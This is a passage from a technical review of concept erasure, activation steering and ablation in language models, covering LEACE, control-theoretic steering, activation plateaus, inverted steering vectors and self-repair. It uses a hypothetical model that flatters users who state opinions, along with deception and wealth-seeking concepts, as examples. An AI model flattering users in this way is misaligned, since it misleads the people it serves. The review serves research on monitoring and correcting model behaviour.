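| Finding tubes, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding tubes within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting collapsed lungs, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting collapsed lungs, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

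After LEACE, the embeddings still reveal more about who has a tube than the diagnosis does, with an AUC of 0.771 within a diagnosis. An auditor who checks only the overall AUC might miss this, because LEACE brought that figure below 0.886, the AUC from knowing the diagnosis alone. TC-LEACE leaks about as much within a diagnosis but preserves far more of the linear probe's accuracy. On the celebrity faces, its advantage appeared mainly for strongly correlated attributes.

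Most of the leakage within a diagnosis was nonlinear, since a linear attacker reached an AUC of only 0.606 after LEACE. When He and colleagues computed LEACE on the released embeddings themselves, which removes sampling error, the linear attacker's AUC fell to 0.564 for one diagnosis and 0.530 for the other. The two goals do conflict, but here the conflict mattered less than the limits of linear erasure.

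Using the concept label during erasure can make the leakage worse. If the label is known for every input, the smallest edit subtracts each class's average offset, according to *LEACE*. He and colleagues tested this kind of subtraction on the X-rays. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network then detected tubes more easily than in the original embeddings, with an AUC 0.066 to 0.142 higher. The average offset for patients with a tube includes the typical signs of a collapsed lung. Subtracting it from their embeddings therefore creates a difference between them and other patients with the same diagnosis.

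These experiments used images, but the proofs apply to any vectors. If a team's examples of deception are mostly about money, erasing deception could make the mean activations for deceptive and honest prompts equal overall, while leaving the two kinds of activations distinguishable among prompts about money.

### Unreadable activations and unchanged behaviour

Erasing a concept from a model's activations does not guarantee a change in the model's behaviour. The guarantee limits what a newly trained classifier can recover from the activations, but behaviour depends on the model's later layers, whose weights stay fixed.

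Behaviour can change while the concept remains readable. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever one component of the activation is above 1. A filter that shrinks this component from 3 to 0.3 stops the refusal, but a new probe can still recover the original value. Behaviour can also stay the same after a concept becomes unreadable. The later layers may never have used the direction that the probe relied on, as seems to have happened with Yap's probe for risk calibration. They may also recover the concept from other token positions or from a nonlinear trace, or compensate for the edit in some other way.

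Experiments on erasure rarely test behaviour. Razdan and Balamurugan generated no text after applying LEACE or INLP, so the fall in probe accuracy doesn't show whether the models became less sycophantic. Simai and colleagues generated text, but they used a steering method based on their decoder. They computed how the reconstruction changes when its label switches from toxic to non-toxic, and added that difference to the activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074, while an ordinary steering vector lowered it to 0.076 with slightly less fluent text. Because the method adds to the original activation, the edited activation may still contain information that the decoder failed to reconstruct, including traces of toxicity. The experiment is evidence that the decoder is useful for steering, but it doesn't show that erasure reduces toxicity.

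If a model computed its output only from activations with a concept perfectly erased, the output would also be independent of that concept. But the unwanted behaviour could continue at the same rate in every group. Suppose a model flatters 60% of users who state an opinion and 10% of those who don't, and the groups are equally large. After erasing whether the user stated an opinion, the model might flatter 35% of each group, which leaves the overall rate unchanged. Erasure could even be harmful for refusal, because a model with no information about whether requests are harmful couldn't refuse harmful ones more often than harmless ones.

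## How far do linear predictions hold inside a nonlinear network?

The layers that turn an edited activation into behaviour are nonlinear, so predicting the effect of an intervention as Jv can fail. The theory of inverse problems also covers nonlinear forward maps, provided the linear approximation is accurate enough.

### The tangential cone condition

Let F(v) be the output that an intervention v produces, and F′(v) the Jacobian at v. The tangential cone condition requires

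‖F(v) − F(w) − F′(v)(v − w)‖ ≤ η‖F(v) − F(w)‖

for every pair of interventions v and w in some region around the starting point. The left side is the error of the linear prediction, and the right side is a fraction η of the actual change in output. Clason requires η to be below ½, so the predicted change must be between half and one and a half times as long as the actual one.

Smoothness alone doesn't ensure that the error of a linear prediction is small relative to the change in output. For a smooth map, the error is at most a constant times the squared length of the step, but this bound doesn't shrink when the output changes less. Suppose a step of length 0.1 goes in a weak direction with a singular value of 0.001. The predicted change is 0.0001, but a smooth map could easily have an error of 0.005, which is 50 times larger. The relative error is therefore hardest to keep small in weak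 directions, and ill-posed problems have many of those.

If the condition holds, a nonlinear version of Landweber iteration works. It recomputes the Jacobian at every step:

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ + F′(vₙ)ᵀ(y − F(vₙ))

Here y is the target, scaled along with F so that no singular value of the Jacobian exceeds 1. Clason proves that no step moves v further from the solution while the misfit is at least 2(1 + η)/(1 − 2η) times the noise level δ. Stopping at a slightly larger multiple gives a result that approaches a solution as the noise shrinks to zero. The formula gives 2 for a linear map, 5 at η = 0.25 and 14 at η = 0.4, so the iteration has to stop at a worse fit when the map is more strongly curved.

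### A saturating example

The function F(v) = tanh v has a slope of 1 at v = 0, so the linear prediction for tanh v from 0 is v. As v grows, tanh v levels off at 1.

| v | Actual change, tanh v | Error of the prediction | Error relative to actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.038 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.238 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.905 | 0.595 | 0.66 |

The ratio passes ½ near v = 1.29, but this checks only predictions that start from 0. The slope at v = 1.29 is 0.26, so the predicted change on going back to 0 is 0.34. The actual change is 0.86, an error of 61%. The bound holds for every pair only if the region shrinks to between about −1.02 and 1.02.

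Clason's theorem also requires a solution within half the region's radius of the starting point, so here the theorem covers only targets up to about 0.47. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the iteration starting from 0 also reaches a target of 0.9, even though the solution, v = 1.47, is farther away than the theorem allows.

### Which networks meet the condition?

Aarset, Holler and Nguyen (2022), in *Learning-informed parameter identification in nonlinear time-dependent PDEs*, establish the condition for a network much simpler than a language model. They study equations for processes such as heat transfer and chemical reactions, in which a small feed-forward network replaces an unknown term. The network takes a few numbers as input, outputs one, and has no attention or normalization layers. Their result covers particular combinations of equation and network.

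None of the language-model experiments below estimates η. A team could easily check one pair of interventions by running the model with each and comparing the difference in output with the linear prediction. The condition has to hold for every pair in the region, though, so checking a sample of pairs could refute it but not prove it.

### Steering with a linear model of each layer

In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) make linear predictions one layer at a time. Their method treats the layers as steps in time and adds a push to the last token's activation after each layer. The linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool in control engineering, computes the pushes that minimize a weighted sum of the squared deviations from a target and the squared lengths of the pushes.

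This resembles Tikhonov regularization spread over many layers. If only the next layer mattered, and the deviation had weight q and the push had weight r, the push would cancel a fraction q/(q + r) of the predicted deviation.

The method predicts how a push affects later layers by replacing each layer with its Jacobian at the average activation for prompts that show the wanted behaviour. The size of each push depends on the gap between the concept's target strength and its measured strength at that layer, so later pushes can correct errors in earlier predictions.

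The method computes the Jacobians once and reuses them for every prompt, which makes sense only if the Jacobians vary little between prompts. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the score was about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in the middle layers, where it was around 0.5 for prompts about the same concept.

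However, the score compares only the Jacobians' strongest output directions and ignores their input directions. If one Jacobian responds only to a push in direction 1 and another only to a push in direction 2, but both produce the same output direction, they score 1 even though a push in either direction alone affects only one of them. High scores are therefore encouraging but don't show that a fixed push has similar effects on different prompts.

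### The tracking bound

Skifstad and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the activations stray from a planned path. They assume that each layer is twice continuously differentiable and that its linearization error is at most L/2 times the squared deviation, for some constant L. The bound adds up the errors from all earlier layers, each shrunk or magnified by the layers in between.

Suppose every layer adds an error of length e. If each later layer halves the deviation, the total stays below 2e. If each later layer increases it by 10%, the total can reach about 165e after 30 layers. So the bound is useful only if the pushes make deviations shrink.

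The estimate of L came from the largest error in a sample of runs. With this estimate, the bound held at every layer of Gemma-2-2B in ten test runs, but the largest error in a sample may be smaller than the worst possible one. The bound was looser for jailbreak prompts and Japanese text, though the activations still followed the path well.

The theorem also assumes a controller that responds to every deviation from a fixed path. The steering method responds only to the gap along the concept's direction, so the bound doesn't directly cover the steering experiments.

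### Do the Jacobians improve steering?

One of the paper's baselines has the same targets and also corrects itself as it goes, but uses no Jacobians, so the comparison in the next table shows how much the linear model adds. Toxicity is the percentage of toxic continuations, and the truthfulness score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Model | Toxicity: unsteered | Without Jacobians | With Jacobians | Truthfulness: unsteered | Without Jacobians | With Jacobians |
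|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 48.6 | 58.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 53.2 | 61.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 |

The linear model helped in every row, though sometimes only slightly. It also had side effects. Steering Qwen2.5-32B towards truthfulness lowered its MMLU accuracy from 82.8% to 75.4%, while steering without Jacobians lowered it to 79.2%. Reducing toxicity left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged but raised Gemma's perplexity from 9.0 to 12.3.

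A separate test on highly toxic prompts lets us compare the methods when they reduce toxicity by about the same amount. Without steering, Llama-3.2-1B gave toxic continuations 44% of the time, and 66% of the word pairs in its text were distinct. When steering reduced toxicity to about 7%, 60% of word pairs were distinct without Jacobians and 54% with them. At about 1% toxicity, 40% were distinct without Jacobians and 48% with them. For this model, the Jacobians preserved variety better only when steering removed nearly all the toxicity.

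These results are evidence that linear predictions can be useful. They are weaker evidence that the predictions are accurate, because feedback can compensate for a poor model.

### Small pushes that later layers absorb

Predictions across many layers are harder. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated an activation at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. In six models, small rotations barely moved it, while larger ones moved it much more. The flat part of the response is called an activation plateau.

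A linear prediction made on a plateau underestimates the effect of a larger change. The function F(v) = 0.1v + v³, made up for illustration, shows this. A test at v = 0.1 gives an output of 0.011, which suggests 0.11 at v = 1, but the actual value is 1.1. The linear prediction based on the slope at 0 is 0.1v, and it misses more than half of the actual change once v exceeds about 0.32. A team that tested only weak versions of an intervention could therefore greatly underestimate its side effects at full strength.

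Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that plateaus result from error correction. A model may represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. Later layers would then need to suppress small disturbances while responding to real features.

One test compared pushes along two candidate features with pushes along mixtures of the two. The exponent p summarizes the results. At p = 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive, perpendicular directions breaks the plateau at the same push length as either direction alone. At higher values of p, the mixture needs a longer push.

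The exponent was about 2.3 for directions from contrasting prompts, such as masculine and feminine sentences, and about 2 for random directions. At p = 2.3, the mixture needs a push only about 5% longer, though the difference appeared in all six models. An exponent of 2 doesn't imply linearity, since the response could be flat at first and steep later in every direction.

These findings may be compatible with those of Skifstad and colleagues. Plateaus become more pronounced with more layers between the push and the measurement, whereas the control method predicts one layer at a time and corrects itself along the way. The plateau experiments mostly used a push at layer 2 and texts only five tokens long, so they don't show how wide plateaus are at the middle layers where researchers usually steer.

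### Vectors that detect a behaviour but suppress it

A direction that detects a behaviour may not promote it, and a team that assumes it will can also make the wrong prediction. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found vectors that detect a behaviour but suppress it. For each attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between token positions, they computed the difference between its mean activations with and without a concept.

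Torop and colleagues tested three models on five concepts, including truthfulness, refusal and wealth-seeking. They steered one head at a time, using only heads that detected the concept well, and kept the three strongest inverted vectors for each of the 15 model-concept pairs. One vector in Qwen 2.5 14B identified wealth-seeking answers with an AUC of 0.97, but adding it steadily lowered the model's wealth-seeking score, and subtracting it raised the score. Because the researchers searched for inverted vectors, these 45 examples don't show how common inversion is.

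Inversion doesn't require nonlinearity. Suppose a head's activation is (1, 1) when a concept is present and (0, 0) when it is absent, so the steering vector is (1, 1). If the gradient of the behaviour score is (1, −2), adding the vector lowers the score by 1. Such a head might suppress a behaviour that other parts of the model produce, and so be active whenever the behaviour occurs. Torop and colleagues leave the cause open, but the example shows why a team needs the gradient as well as a good detector.

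A proposed check that doesn't require generating text steers one head and measures whether later heads that also detect the concept respond as if the concept were more or less present. The sign of the average response correctly classified 82% of 90 vectors as inverted or ordinary, with half of the vectors in each group.

Inference-time intervention steers the attention heads that best detect a concept. Using the check to flip its vectors improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments. The three exceptions all involved Qwen, where flipping reduced the gain in truthfulness, lowering the steered score from 0.91 to 0.86.

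### Self-repair after ablation

Removing a component often changes a network's behaviour less than the component's direct contribution would suggest. This effect is known as self-repair, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews the earlier work on it. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues observed it between the layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to normalization and part to neurons that counteract an earlier component and do so less when that component is removed. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

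Whether a linear prediction can account for self-repair depends on how the repair works. Suppose a component directly adds 10 units to an answer's score, and a later neuron subtracts 0.4 units for every unit the component adds. Removing the component lowers the score by only 6, which looks like repair, because the neuron was already subtracting 4 and now stops. A Jacobian that includes every path through the network would have predicted this drop. If the neuron instead switched on only after the component was removed, the Jacobian of the intact model would not include its effect.

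A single ablation can't distinguish these cases, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the size of the change. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed only in the asserted fact. One or two neurons in each model accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons gradually from their value on one statement to their value on its partner. A dose λ of 1 leaves the neurons unchanged, 0 sets them halfway between the two values, and −1 gives them their value on the partner statement.

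At each dose, the study measured how much later neurons and other small components contributed to the verdict. Plotted against dose, a component's contribution should bend if the component switches on and follow a straight line if the coupling is fixed. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of a component's range. Of 81 components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. In 52 of these, called counterweights, the contribution rose as the core's signal weakened.

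The dose scale also shows why ordinary ablations are hard to compare. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, well beyond a complete swap. If the activations were 3 and −3, the same ablation would be a dose of 0. Researchers who set a neuron to zero on many prompts therefore apply a different dose to each.

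This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair in this task is a coupling already present in the intact model. It doesn't show what happens under every ablation, because responses levelled off beyond a complete swap and many ablations fall in that range. The study also covers only one task and one answer position. The researchers selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical.

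Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation tested, which suggests it plays a smaller role than Rushing and Nanda's account might lead one to expect. Two components can still interact. In models with two core neurons, changing both by a small amount sometimes had a larger effect than the sum of the separate changes, so a team can't always predict the effect of a joint edit by adding up the effects of single edits.

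### Recomputing the Jacobian

If the Jacobian changes along the way, one remedy is to move in stages and recompute it at each stage. Suppose we want tanh v to equal 0.9, starting from v = 0. One full linear step brings it to 0.716. Two more steps bring it to 0.856 and then 0.894 if we recompute the slope each time, but only to 0.795 and then 0.830 if we keep the original slope. The repeated corrections in spectral steering and the small steps in FishBack use the same idea.

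Each nonlinear Landweber step takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network, but the method may need very many steps. Clason's bound on the number of steps grows as 1/δ², where δ is the noise level, so reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the bound by 10,000.

The Levenberg–Marquardt method is faster. At each step it solves a Tikhonov problem for the next change h, minimizing

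‖F′(vₙ)h + F(vₙ) − y‖² + αₙ‖h‖²

Its bound grows only as 1 + |log δ|, which increases about 2.4-fold over the same range. However, each step requires solving a linear system, and the starting point must be close enough to a solution. The theory also requires a stronger cone condition, which replaces η with a constant times the distance between the two interventions, so that predictions become more accurate as that distance shrinks.

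Skifstad and colleagues needed about 13 GB of extra memory to compute full Jacobians directly for Qwen2.5-14B, or 4 GB with a more memory-efficient method. Their controller avoids recomputing the Jacobians by reusing fixed feedback matrices. On Llama-3-8B, these matrices take up 2 GB, and steering slows text generation from 47 to 34 tokens per second.

### Limiting the step and checking the whole model

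Recomputing the Jacobian isn't enough if the first step is far too long. For example, the function 0.1v + v³ is nearly flat near v = 0, where its slope is 0.1. It reaches a target of 1.1 at v = 1, but an unregularized linear step from 0 goes to v = 11, where the output is about 1,332.

Levenberg–Marquardt limits the step by choosing αₙ so that the linear model predicts removing only a set fraction of the remaining misfit. This can still fail on a plateau: with the fraction set to half, the first step is still 5.5. Clason's theory does not cover this case, because the solution lies outside the region where linear predictions are accurate enough. A team could cap the step length, or compare predicted and actual changes and shorten the step when they don't match. Both would require more runs of the model, and very short steps might never leave the plateau.

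Checks on the whole model can catch errors that no single-layer calculation would reveal. The sign check for inverted vectors needs several forward passes for every candidate head. Testing an ablation at several doses takes several times as much compute as testing it at one, but shows whether the response changes linearly with dose. Neither check replaces generating full answers, which takes longer and requires a reliable grader.

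### From one layer to behaviour

Some guarantees about one layer extend to the whole model. If an AlphaEdit update to a single layer leaves that layer's outputs exactly unchanged at every token of a prompt, nothing later in the network changes either, however nonlinear it is, so the model's next-token probabilities for that prompt stay the same. The guarantee extends to the model's answer only if the update also leaves the layer's outputs unchanged on the tokens the model generates.

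If each of 30 later layers can magnify a change by up to 20%, a small leak could grow as much as 237-fold by the end. Plateaus suggest that small disturbances often fade instead, but evidence about typical disturbances doesn't rule out an unusual one that grows.

Guarantees about producing a change are harder to extend to a nonlinear network. GROM's formula gives the best update to one matrix for the chosen examples, and FishBack's gives the smallest predicted side effect to first order. A first-order guarantee holds only for a small enough push, and it doesn't specify how small, because that depends on the curvature of the later layers. Both formulas also apply only to the prompts used to compute them, whereas behaviour unfolds over many tokens and on prompts the team hasn't seen.

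A behavioural test, such as the earlier one with 300 prompts, does not use the linear approximation, so its bound on the failure rate holds for prompts drawn in the same way, however nonlinear the network is.
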